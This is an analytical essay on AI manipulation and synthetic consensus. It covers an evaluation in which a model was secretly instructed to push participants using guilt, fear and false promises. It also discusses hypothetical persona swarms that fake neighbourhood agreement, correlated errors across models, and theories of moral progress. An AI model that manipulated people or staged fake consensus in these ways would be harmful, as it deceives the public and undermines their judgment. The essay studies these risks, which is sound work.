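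The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes that persuaders in a democracy shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share. This rule works fairly well for people, since a lobbyist who fakes outrage usually has a hidden motive. How to apply it to an AI agent is less clear. Taken literally, it would forbid an agent that feels nothing from making any emotional appeal, even by accurately describing a real resident's distress. It would make more sense to ask whether the agent's principal shares the feeling. Some of the residents who send labelled agents to speak for them in Case D may well be angry, but the blower company in Case B probably isn't.

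### Does an AI agent need to intend anything?

People infer someone's intentions from what that person says and stands to gain, and from what they would have been thinking in the same position. None of this transfers easily to an AI agent. Its statements about its aims are more generated text, it may gain nothing from the outcome, and nobody knows what it is like to be in its position, if it is like anything. The relevant choices may also be spread across several parties. For example, a developer trains a model, a company tells it to win residents over, and the model writes a message that makes a widower feel guilty, which neither the developer nor the company asked for or foresaw.

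Even among people, it is unclear whether manipulation requires intention. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate by wanting a result and being reckless about how to get it. Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty. Manne considers the presents manipulative even though the woman never consciously meant them to be.

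The accounts differ in how much they depend on anyone's intention:

| Account | What an investigator would examine | Is an intention required? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Whether listeners could easily have noticed the influence | Not in principle, but some defenders require that someone meant to hide it |
| Bypassing reason | Whether the influence worked without deliberation | No |
| Trickery | Whether listeners were left with false beliefs or unsuitable emotions | Yes in Noggle's early version, no if the standard is objective |
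| Pressure | What listeners stood to lose by refusing | Usually not, though Rudinow's rule needs an aim |
| Indifference | Why the system uses this method of influence | No, if "why" refers to what the method is for |

Klenk argues that the indifference account suits AI systems best because people can ask what a system's method of influence is for without asking what the system intends. The suggestion to watch another video, for instance, serves to keep people watching, not to show them why the next video is worth their time. As a rough test, he proposes comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if the aim had been to reveal reasons to that user. An investigator can only guess at this alternative for a person, but one with access to a language model can give the model the same listener and a different instruction, then read both messages.

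Klenk concedes that every generative AI system might count as manipulative on his account. In 2021 he saw this as a problem of principle, because most AI systems couldn't grasp causes, let alone reasons. That is harder to believe now. The worry shrinks further if what matters is the purpose for which people trained and instructed a system. An assistant trained to present the case on both sides has a different purpose from one rewarded for every signature it collects.

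People could also be responsible for manipulation they didn't take care to prevent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that an algorithm is manipulative when its designer didn't do enough to stop it from influencing people manipulatively. The same reasoning could extend to a principal. If the blower company told its agents to turn the town against petrol and never checked how they did it, not having asked for guilt trips would be a weak excuse.

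### How an evaluation puts a definition to work

Testing a model for manipulation requires a definition that makes manipulation measurable. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The paper separates the process from the outcome and treats the process as harmful in itself, even if the listener doesn't change her mind, because it fails to respect her judgment. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

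Akbulut and colleagues tested the model Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, which covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy, how they would split an investment between two funds, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards with one-sided arguments. The others discussed the topic for at least five exchanges with the model, which followed a hidden instruction to push them in one direction.

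For half of those who talked to the model, the instruction included both the hidden goal and specific manipulative tactics to use. For the rest, it included the hidden goal but told the model not to deceive people or invent information. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The funds, supplements and charities were fictional.

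To measure the process, another language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the model that wasn't.

More manipulation didn't reliably lead to more influence. On public policy, both versions of the model moved people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, but neither version beat the other. The model was most effective in finance, where the version told to manipulate did better at strengthening opinions people already leaned towards, but not on the other measures. In health the results were mixed, and the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two.

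Participants tended to change less in the direction the model was pushing when it appealed to guilt or fear, and more when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

The outcome figures show that conversation can influence people, but not how much of that influence was manipulative. Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy" for that reason. They suggest that people in the finance studies may have engaged more deeply with the technical details by talking them through, in which case part of the effect was ordinary teaching.

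The choice of definition also affects the process figures. The model's goal was hidden from every participant who talked to it. On the hidden-influence account, close to 100% of conversations in both groups therefore involved attempted manipulation, even in the group with a reported rate of 8.8%. Klenk doubts that anyone can identify manipulation from wording alone. A sentence like "you promised to give it to me" could be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. Readers of a public forum, unlike Akbulut and colleagues, don't know what a model has been told to do.

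### More than one speaker

The accounts and the evaluation both start from one speaker and one listener. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study only partly addresses the manipulation of groups. The study also doesn't test models as tools for producing influence campaigns.

Suppose the company's 50 personas each post one true point about leaf blowers, such as how loud they are, what is in their exhaust or how their prices compare. No post contains a lie, a threat or an appeal to guilt. If a single model told a resident that her whole street had turned against petrol, an evaluator could count that as pressure to conform, one of the eight tactics. Together, the 50 posts can exert the same pressure without any of them mentioning what the neighbours think, so an evaluator who checked them one at a time would pass them all.

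The philosophical accounts can cover this case if the whole campaign counts as the attempt to influence, because the company's role is hidden and residents form a false belief about how many of their neighbours object. But someone first has to notice that the posts are part of one campaign.

The effects can also reach people the company never deceived. Suppose the personas convince a hundred residents that the town has turned against petrol blowers, and those residents come to sincerely disapprove of the blowers themselves. Ben now faces real disapproval from his neighbours. In a similar example from Rudinow, a man pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but her hospital's rules oblige her to admit him on the officer's request. Like the psychiatrist, Ben may not be deceived, because his beliefs about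 his neighbours may all be true. His neighbours have done nothing wrong in telling him what they think, but he is still under pressure that the company created by deceiving them.

In Case E, where 50 residents' AI assistants all drift to the same view, there may be no manipulator. Nobody wanted the drift, it serves no purpose, and Klenk's account of manipulation excludes purely accidental influence. Even if the residents sincerely agree with what they post, a reader who took the posts for 50 separate judgments would be mistaken.

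## Why does it matter how many independent voices there are?

Counting repeated posts as separate judgments can turn very weak evidence into near-certainty. Suppose a claim is spreading on the leaf-blower forum that fumes drift into the primary school's classrooms. A reader finds this unlikely and puts the odds that it is true at 1 to 10. Then someone posts that she has smelled the fumes there. People easily confuse smells, so suppose a witness would report fumes 60% of the time if the claim is true and 40% of the time if it is false. The report is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the reader should multiply her odds by 1.5, which raises them to 1.5 to 10.

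If twenty people report the smell, and none of them is influenced by the others, she multiplies by 1.5 twenty times:

0.1 × 1.5²⁰ ≈ 332

Odds of 332 to 1 are close to certainty. But if one source runs all twenty accounts, the last nineteen posts add no evidence, and the odds stay at 0.15 to 1. If that source is a company that would have posted the same thing whether or not it was true, the first post adds no evidence either, and the odds should be lower still.

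Even a small suspicion that one source runs all the accounts can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. If the claim is true, the chance that twenty independent witnesses all report fumes is still only about 1 in 27,000, because each has a 40% chance of not reporting them. Twenty accounts with one owner always agree. If the reader initially sees a 1 in 100 chance that a single source runs all the accounts, their complete agreement should leave her with odds of about 0.15 to 1 that the claim is true, as if she had heard one witness. Even a one in a million chance would reduce the odds from 332 to 1 to 9 to 1.

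On a real forum, people who smelled nothing mostly don't post, so agreement among those who do is less suspicious but also less informative. In a town of 200 such witnesses, about 80 would report fumes even if there were none, and anyone could collect twenty sincere posts from them. An honest campaign that gathers testimony has this problem too.

Witnesses can count separately even if they have been in contact. *Belief dependence* (2019), a philosophy paper, proposes asking whether we should have expected them to agree. If we could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of them holding it alone. A resident who reads the first post and walks to the school to check might have smelled nothing, so her agreement adds evidence about the fumes that simply repeating the post would not.

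### Do copies of one model count separately?

AI models usually fall somewhere between twenty strangers and twenty accounts with one owner. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough way to place them. If n voices make errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent voices. A correlation of 0 means that one voice's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and 1 means that they always go wrong together.

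*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In the main test, the average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine models worth about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Questions that are hard for everyone explained only about 7% to 14% of the shortfall.

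Putting the effective number of voices into the fumes example gives a rough idea of what is at stake:

| Average correlation between errors | What twenty voices are worth | Odds if all twenty report fumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 332 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.34 to 1 |
| 0.39 | 2.4 | 0.26 to 1 |
| 0.77 | 1.3 | 0.17 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 to 1 |

Adding more voices soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.39, a million voices would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, and the odds would still be below 0.3 to 1.

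The 0.77 in the table comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026). Spiro asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the answers to 568 questions that had since been settled, and calls the three "a single oracle with noise". The figure probably overstates how similarly the models reason. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

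People aren't fully independent either. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Fifty neighbours who read the same local newspaper are worth fewer than fifty independent witnesses, but probably more than fifty copies of a model.

Giving each copy a different persona is unlikely to fix this. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, and found that together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a new prompt helped little compared with adding a model from a different family. Checking product labels isn't the same as arguing about leaf blowers, but the result suggests that an operator who gives one model fifty personas gets fewer than fifty independent judgments.

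Using different companies' models may not help much either. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers. In a study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Newer models have since overtaken those in both studies, but this last finding gives little reason to expect that progress alone will make models more independent.

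Agreement between models can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes the majority answer of separately trained models on reasoning problems and reports that this can outperform models trained to grade the steps of a solution. The method depends on the models making different mistakes.

A single model may also be a more reliable source than any of the neighbours. If its answer reflects the research on small engines well enough to multiply the odds by 50, reading it once moves the reader's odds from 1:10 to 5:1. The reader would be wrong to multiply by 50 again each time another resident pastes in the same answer.

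When copies of one model serve different people, their independence depends on what each person contributes. If fifty residents tell their agents what they smelled outside a school, the agents can pass on fifty observations. But if the residents only ask whether fumes are harmful, the agents will mostly pass on one answer fifty times. A post that mixes a resident's observations with the model's answer is hard to weigh unless it makes clear which part came from the resident.

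Shared training also affects how agents phrase things. In the shape-description game that Chen and colleagues ran with mixed groups, the agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's before anyone had interacted. When agents made up a third of a group, they contributed 61% of the words in its final shared vocabulary. A person who hears the same phrase from several agents could easily think it had spread through the group, when the agents had used it from the start.

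It is less clear whether people's own judgments are becoming more alike because they consult the same models. Spiro examined 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. Human forecasts moved towards the models' predictions, but their movement towards the truth explained this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. These forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Residents who ask an assistant about two-stroke engines might defer to it more.

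### Numbers as a guide to approval

The reader may also want to know what their neighbours will think of them, and for that question copied opinions count as much as independent ones. Suppose fifty residents disapprove of petrol blowers because they all believed the same misleading leaflet. Ben learns no more about fumes from their agreement than he would from the leaflet, but he still has fifty disapproving neighbours. To judge how his neighbours will see him, he needs to know how many real people disapprove, however they formed that opinion.

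False numbers can therefore change people's behaviour without changing their beliefs about the merits. Ben may be sure his blower is harmless and still put it away if he believes a quarter of the town will hold it against him.

The five cases look quite different once we count approval and evidence separately:

| Case | Accounts against petrol blowers | Residents who really disapprove | Independent judgments about fumes |
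|---|---|---|---|
| A: residents organise openly | 50 | 50 | Fewer than 50, since they met and talked |
| B: a company runs personas | 50 | Possibly none | At most 1 |
| C: a group runs one labelled agent | 1 | The group's local members | About 1, unless it passes on members' observations |
| D: residents send labelled agents | 50 | 50, if the agents represent them faithfully | Few on general facts, more on what residents noticed themselves |
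| E: assistants drift to one view | 50 | Up to 50, if the residents came to agree | Few, where the view came from the model |

In Case A, the residents' judgments aren't independent, but they held their meeting openly, so readers can take that lack of independence into account. Case E is more awkward because Ben would face real disapproval from people who sincerely hold their view, even though that view is based on little more than one model's leaning.

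### Synthetic consensus and AI swarms

The company in Case B creates what Schroeder and colleagues call synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people agree. Readers can misjudge both the evidence and the approval because they overestimate how many people have looked into the matter and how many would disapprove of them for disagreeing.

The version of the paper that Science published in January 2026 defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

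1. keep lasting identities and memories;
2. coordinate towards shared aims while varying their tone and content;
3. adapt in real time to engagement, signals from the platform and people's responses;
4. operate with minimal human oversight;
5. can work across platforms.

The first two features do the most to hide that the accounts aren't independent. An account that has complained about parking and missed bin collections for two years looks like a neighbour, and fifty accounts that each put the point differently look like fifty people who thought about it. The other three mainly make the deception cheaper, more responsive and wider in reach. A campaign can create synthetic consensus without all five; in a small town, one patient employee could run fifty accounts by hand.

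Much of what Schroeder and colleagues document falls short of a swarm. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. Language models have shifted deep-seated beliefs in the laboratory. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda has copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that language models will be trained on them. The paper's main example of an older influence campaign, Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, relied on human operators and had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

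Schroeder and colleagues' larger claims are projections. They expect that a swarm could test millions of small variations in wording and make a view look popular across communities that normally disagree. They describe the harms to democracy as conditional and more likely where platforms reward engagement over authenticity. Their examples are good evidence that many of the parts needed for such a swarm exist, but much weaker evidence that anyone has combined them successfully.

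They also warn that people may start accusing real users of being bots. The fumes example gives this worry some support. If a small chance that twenty witnesses share a source removes most of the value of their evidence, then honest residents lose credibility as soon as readers know that swarms are possible, and posting more does little to restore it.

### What happens when one person faces several agents

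Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Participants knew that the agents were AI. Every group heard the same set of arguments, whether from one agent or from several taking turns.

When the agents disagreed with participants, people facing three agents moved about 0.5 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people facing one moved about 0.2 points away. Five agents had no reliable advantage over one. Song and colleagues report that more people in the five-agent group rejected the agents' arguments and moved further from the agents' position. They suggest that five opponents provoked reactance, the tendency to resist when we feel that someone is trying to take away our freedom to choose. This resistance seems to depend on being opposed, since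 five agents who agreed with participants made their views more extreme than three did. The experiment counts against assuming that more accounts always persuade more people, but with only about 30 people in each group, it can't establish that three is the most persuasive number.

Song and colleagues also asked why people felt influenced. On a seven-point scale, the feeling of having to agree rose from about 2.9 with one agent to about 3.8 with five. How much people said they relied on the agents for information did not reliably differ. One participant said the five agents were like "a high school clique that I wasn't a part of". People seem to have recognised that five agents weren't five separate sources, but felt outnumbered anyway. Labelling AI agents may therefore help readers discount repeated evidence without removing much of the social pressure.

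Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, varied how many AI agents opposed a participant and when. Over four rounds, each of the 127 participants discussed one factual claim, such as whether koalas are bears, and one question of value or preference, such as whether customers must always tip, with three agents that all ran on GPT-4o. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In the minority condition, one opposed the participant and two agreed. The diffusion condition started the same way, but the two supporters switched sides in the third and fourth rounds.

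On factual claims, people in the majority condition changed their answers the most, but in different directions. About 24% moved consistently towards the agents, 17% moved consistently away, and the rest did some of each. On value questions, the size of the change didn't differ detectably between conditions, and only about one person in ten ever switched sides.

That may not be reassuring for debates about norms, because these participants had no reason to care what the agents thought of them after the half-hour was up, whereas Ben will see his neighbours every week. Participants also knew they were talking to AI, so neither experiment tests a campaign like the one in Case B.

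The diffusion condition comes closer to how a norm spreads, although the experimenters had scheduled in advance when others would join the minority. By the last round, people in this condition had gained more confidence in their answers to factual questions than people facing a lone dissenter. One said that when others joined the minority, "I felt I must have missed something."

Others were more suspicious, including one participant who faced unanimous agents and said "it looked coordinated or scripted", wondering why nobody raised a counterpoint. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) analysed these reactions further and found that people who suspected coordination often held their original view more firmly. Some dismissed the agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and treated the dissenter as more independent. Lee and Lee suggest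 that interfaces should show whether agents share memory, tools or sources, and warn about "consensus theater", in which a system stages agreement to steer people.

Disagreement is a reasonable sign of independence, as the twenty witnesses showed, but it is easy to fake. The blower company could have eight of its fifty personas defend petrol at first and then pretend to be persuaded one by one.

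## When is a change of norms moral progress, and do the means matter?

Suppose the blower company's personas succeed. The town turns against petrol, the mornings become quieter, and parents at the primary school stop worrying about fumes. If residents later learn that the company invented fifty neighbours, some might say that the town is better off anyway, and others that the company tricked the town and a trick can't be moral progress. Moral progress means a change for the better in norms or moral beliefs. Philosophers who write about it divide in much the same way as the residents, with some looking at what a change achieves and others at how people came to make it. Many test their theories on the abolition of slavery, because hardly anyone now doubts that it was progress.

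The British campaign is also a good test of means because it used so many. Abolitionism became a mass movement soon after campaigners set up a national committee in 1787, with a burst of publicity and petitions between 1788 and 1792, according to Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade*. Campaigners publicised atrocities such as the one on the slave ship Zong, whose captain threw 130 slaves overboard to claim insurance for their deaths. In 1788 John Newton, the clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", published a pamphlet that began by confessing his own part in the trade, according to The Open University's *Wilberforce and slavery*. Abolitionists also boycotted sugar. Their best-known images were a pottery medallion of a kneeling man in chains, captioned "Am I not a man and a brother?", and a diagram of people packed into the hold of the slave ship Brookes. Parliament abolished the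 trade in 1807 and slavery in the empire in 1833.

### Judging the outcome

Singer (1981) argues in *The Expanding Circle* that to justify our actions to other people, we have to treat our own interests as no more important than the similar interests of others, since they have no reason to accept "because it suits me". He then considers rival principles, such as a rule never to lie. If people support the rule because it is good for everyone, they are already relying on equal consideration of interests. If they merely like the rule, their liking deserves the same weight as any other preference. If they think it is true regardless of what anyone wants, they have to explain what such a truth could be and how they know it. A believer in rights could ask for the same explanation of equal consideration. Singer answers that his principle needs only the facts that we have interests and can take a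 view broader than our own.

He compares reasoning to an escalator, which is hard to leave once we have stepped on. People who have learned to justify themselves within their tribe find it hard to explain why they owe outsiders no justification. In 1790, for example, France abolished a law that stopped foreigners from inheriting property there. The Napoleonic Code soon limited this right to foreigners whose own countries gave the French the same right, but France removed that limit in 1819.

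On this view, abolition was progress because it meant counting the interests of people whom Europeans had treated as a resource. The same method would settle the leaf-blower question by weighing the owners' saved time against the harm to their neighbours' sleep and lungs. That verdict doesn't depend on who posted what on the forum. Singer could still condemn the company, but only for whatever harm the deception did.

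History gives some reason to doubt that Singer's escalator of reason produces moral progress by itself. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown argues that people in many civilisations questioned slavery, and slaves rebelled against it, but lasting and successful moral advocacy against it arose only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several societies to have produced such a movement. Singer allows that other forces can hold reasoning back, so Brown's point doesn't refute him. But it suggests that abolition depended on people campaigning for it, which makes their methods harder to ignore.

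Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, think a wider circle of moral concern is only one of about ten kinds of moral progress. The circle can also widen by mistake, for instance when people give moral standing to sacred objects at the expense of living beings. Other kinds of progress don't involve the circle, such as when people stopped condemning loans at interest or began to condemn duels. A norm against petrol blowers would resemble the change on duels, which Buchanan and Powell call "proper moralization", but the town is arguing about whether it would be proper to condemn the blowers.

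Buchanan and Powell begin with outcomes, but they find that whether we should call a change moral progress also depends on how it came about. In 212 the Roman emperor Caracalla extended citizenship to all free men in the empire. If he did it to raise taxes and recruit soldiers, as some historians suspect, the edict was still an improvement, but Buchanan and Powell hesitate to call it moral progress without qualification. Moral progress in what they call the robust sense must either improve people's moral capacities, such as moral reasoning or sympathy, or come about through them. They don't insist on this sense and say that little in their book depends on it.

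If residents gave up their blowers only because they feared the disapproval of people who didn't exist, the town's quieter mornings would be much like Caracalla's edict. If the personas' posts led residents to think about a neighbour who works nights, the case would be mixed. Buchanan and Powell require only that moral capacities play a significant part, and almost every large reform has also had other causes. University of South Wales' *Cardinal Newman*, for example, attributes the end of British slavery partly to political crises that split the pro-slavery coalition.

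Buchanan and Powell's theory of why moral circles widen gives a further reason to care about means. Some species of water flea grow armour only if they detect predators in the water. Buchanan and Powell suggest that people similarly become more tribal when they detect threats from outsiders, such as disease or competition for food, and that inclusive morality spreads when such threats recede. People learn about threats largely from one another, so powerful people who stand to gain from a false alarm can undo earlier progress by raising one. The evolutionary part of the theory is an inference from scattered evidence, including comparisons with chimpanzees and bonobos, and they say their case for optimism doesn't depend on all of it. But if they are right about threats, a campaign that establishes a good norm by making people afraid of a group may still make the town less decent overall.

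### Judging how the change came about

People can't use an outcome as a public test while the cause is in dispute, because they don't agree on which outcome is better. Suppose the forum's moderators allowed campaigners to invent supporters as long as the cause was right. The battery company would invent neighbours who want quiet, a petrol company would invent neighbours who want to be left alone, and both could sincerely claim to qualify. The moderators would have to allow both campaigns or decide the argument themselves, and there would be little point in having a forum if they decided it.

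The slavery debate shows that sincere belief is weak evidence that a moral view is right. Slaveholders wrote volumes arguing that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, and many believed it. John Newton had no moral scruples about the slave trade while he worked in it. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, therefore proposes that we evaluate the process of change, so that we don't assume the answer we favour. If a change came about through learning, in particular by reducing bias or trying out other ways of living, we have some reason to think it was an improvement.

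In *Moral progress*, Kitcher also looks at the process, and treats progress as moving away from a problem rather than towards a known ideal. In *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, a review of the book, Kellogg (2022) describes the method, which starts when someone resents something that accepted morality permits. An urgent complaint calls for a conversation in which everyone with a stake is represented and the participants use the best available information and engage with one another. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of decisions justified in this way.

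In the town, the conversation would need to include both the nurse who sleeps during the day and the gardener who would earn less with a rake. The company's personas would spoil it even if all their claims about noise were true, because participants are supposed to be open to one another's needs, and they would be sympathising with personas that have no needs.

One commentator in Kitcher's book objects that much moral progress has come from oppressed people seizing power, not from conversation. Kitcher agrees that past progress was messier than his method, which he offers as a way to make future progress faster and less bloody. Kellogg thinks both sides neglect how conflict changes habits. American women won the vote through more than discussion. Few of the men who claimed that women were too frail for public life had invited women to discuss the matter, but women undercut that claim by taking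 jobs in large numbers during the First World War.

Kitcher's standard is also hard to use during a dispute, because the ideal conversation mostly doesn't take place and each side can say that it would have won. Moderators can at least check whether any real participants are missing or any apparent ones are fake.

Anderson's account deals better with conflict, because she doesn't expect powerful people to overcome their self-interest by reasoning. In a 2018 podcast interview, the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, she gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who argued that women should have equal rights immediately because anything less violated their rights. Careful argument did not remove his bias about slavery, however. He held that it violated the slaves' rights, but proposed to free them so gradually that most would have waited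 decades.

Anderson's remedy is what she calls contention. People burdened by a rule complain about it, refuse to follow it and disrupt the activities that depend on it, until the powerful can no longer assume that everyone accepts it. Contention also provides evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved, which answered the happy-slave argument better than any counterargument.

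She also thinks that numbers matter. One or two people who dislike slavery don't show that it is wrong, but hundreds of thousands who organise against it are strong evidence that people can't all accept it. As with the neighbours' disapproval of leaf blowers, people need not have reached their view independently for it to count, but forged signatures don't add to the number of people who reject slavery. The British petitioners could speak only for themselves, though, and the best evidence of what enslaved people would accept came from enslaved people.

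After abolition, Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to work out what free labour would mean. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats their attempts as experiments in living and finds that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. The town could try something similar on a small scale, with a month of raking followed by a meeting that the gardeners attend.

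Large or disruptive movements don't always promote the better norm. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, which summarises Anderson's work, notes that social movements can also be reactionary. Anderson can answer that objections from people with little power deserve special attention because others have been able to ignore them. It was clear who those people were in the case of slavery, but in a dispute over leaf blowers, both a nurse kept awake by the noise and a low-paid gardener have a claim to that attention.

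### Old concepts and national shame

Moody-Adams's account in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999) doesn't fit neatly on either side. She holds that moral beliefs progress when people understand more deeply the moral concepts they already have, and that moral practices progress when people build that understanding into behaviour and institutions. For example, the medallion's buyers already knew what they owed a brother, and its question was meant to make them notice whom they had left out.

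Buchanan and Powell object that some progress requires new concepts, such as the concept of sexual harassment, which gave victims a way to say what had happened to them. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* questions whether insight has to come before practice. Moody-Adams herself gives practice a large role in *Making Space for Justice*, treating movements from abolitionism to #MeToo as sources of moral inquiry.

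In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that people abandoned duelling, footbinding and the Atlantic slave trade, long after the arguments against them were known, because the practices came to seem dishonourable. For example, Lord Stanley, the minister responsible for the colonies in 1833, called slavery a disgrace that Britons would no longer tolerate in their national system.

Shame can help people see that a practice is wrong, but Appiah explains how it moves people without saying which way it should move them. Concern for honour, for example, also kept men duelling. Buchanan and Powell similarly object that Appiah gives no standard for measuring progress. Shame is also easy to induce artificially, because people feel it before an audience and a company can supply one.

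We can compare the accounts by supposing that abolitionists had forged a large share of their petitions:

| Account | Why abolition was progress | What the forgery would have damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Singer | It gave more equal weight to everyone's interests | Nothing in that verdict, though the forgery could do separate harm |
| Buchanan and Powell | It was an improvement, and moral appeals helped bring it about | Its claim to be robust progress, if the forgery did most of the work |
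| Kitcher | People would keep it after fair and informed conversations | The conversation, by adding participants with no stake |
| Anderson | Contention corrected the bias of the powerful | The evidence of how many people refused to accept slavery |
| Moody-Adams | People understood equality more deeply | Little, if they really did come to understand it |
| Appiah | Slavery came to seem dishonourable | The basis of the shame, which depended partly on how others seemed to see it |

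### If real reformers broke the rules

A test strict enough to rule out the company's methods might also rule out those of the abolitionists, who coordinated their campaign from a committee and used images meant to upset people. Neither practice seems a serious problem, though secrecy and falsehood are harder to excuse. Readers knew that the petitions came from an organised movement, and horror was a fitting response to what the Brookes diagram showed.

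Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery in North Carolina, published *Incidents in the Life of a Slave Girl* in 1861 as "Linda Brent". The book describes how her master sexually abused her and how relatives hid her, and she changed other people's names in it too. A rule requiring every author to use a real name would have exposed her and them, and probably would have kept her testimony from the public. The evidence most important to Anderson's account often comes from people like Jacobs, who have the most to fear from speaking.

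But Jacobs was a real witness writing under a false name. Readers who took Linda Brent to be one woman who had lived through slavery were right. Her editor, Lydia Maria Child, put her own name on the book and vouched that she knew the author. Many later scholars still took it for fiction, until Jean Fagan Yellin used Jacobs's letters in the 1980s to establish who had written it. A pseudonym can therefore be honest and still make the speaker somewhat less credible, though someone trustworthy can partly restore her credibility by vouching for her.

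To separate pseudonymity from deception, we need to ask whether the name misleads readers about how many people are speaking or about what entitles them to be believed. A slaveholder who wrote as a contented slave would still have been one author using one name, but readers would have taken him for a witness to something he had never experienced. A blower salesman who posts once as a retired nurse misleads readers in the same way.

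Olaudah Equiano's *Interesting Narrative* (1789), one of the abolitionists' most influential books, describes a childhood in Africa and a voyage on a slave ship. His biographer Vincent Carretta found a baptismal record and a naval muster roll that give his birthplace as Carolina, and historians disagree about where he was born. If Equiano invented the voyage, he misled readers about what he had seen, though other people had made such voyages and described similar horrors. Abolition would still be progress, but it would be odd to excuse the falsehood on the grounds that slavery was wrong, since readers were using the book to help them decide how wrong it was.

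Reformers have also faked public support. In 1848 the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men, presented Parliament with a petition that their leader said had more than five million signatures. Commons clerks counted fewer than two million, including "Queen Victoria" and "Mr Punch". The fakes made it easy to ridicule a petition that a very large number of people had really signed. Parliament later granted most of the Chartists' demands, so we can say both that their cause was largely right and that the forged signatures wronged Parliament and the honest signatories.

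Some deception in reform movements was meant to protect people rather than to persuade anyone. People who hid fugitive slaves lied to slave catchers to prevent a capture, whatever the catchers thought of slavery. A campaign to change a norm is different because it asks the public to decide, and the public can't decide well if the campaign has falsified the evidence.

### Could the campaigners admit what they were doing?

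Theories of civil disobedience have long dealt with a similar question. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls made publicity part of the definition of civil disobedience. The protester breaks the law openly because she is addressing the majority's sense of justice, and people can hardly respond to an appeal hidden from them. Critics such as Kimberley Brownlee reply that advance notice may let the authorities stop the protest, so owning up afterwards can be enough. Candice Delmas goes further and defends some disobedience that stays covert.

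These replies weaken the condition most where secrecy protects people or makes an action possible, and less where the message itself is false. A protester who enters a building at night and explains herself in the morning has still told the public who she is and what she wants. The company can't reveal that it wrote the fifty posts without defeating their purpose, because residents would stop counting them as the views of neighbours.

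Immanuel Kant proposed a general version of this idea. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Publicity*, 2005). Jacobs could have announced her principle of hiding her name from people who might harm her, and it would still have served its purpose. But a plan to invent neighbours so that people feel outnumbered stops working as soon as those people hear about it.

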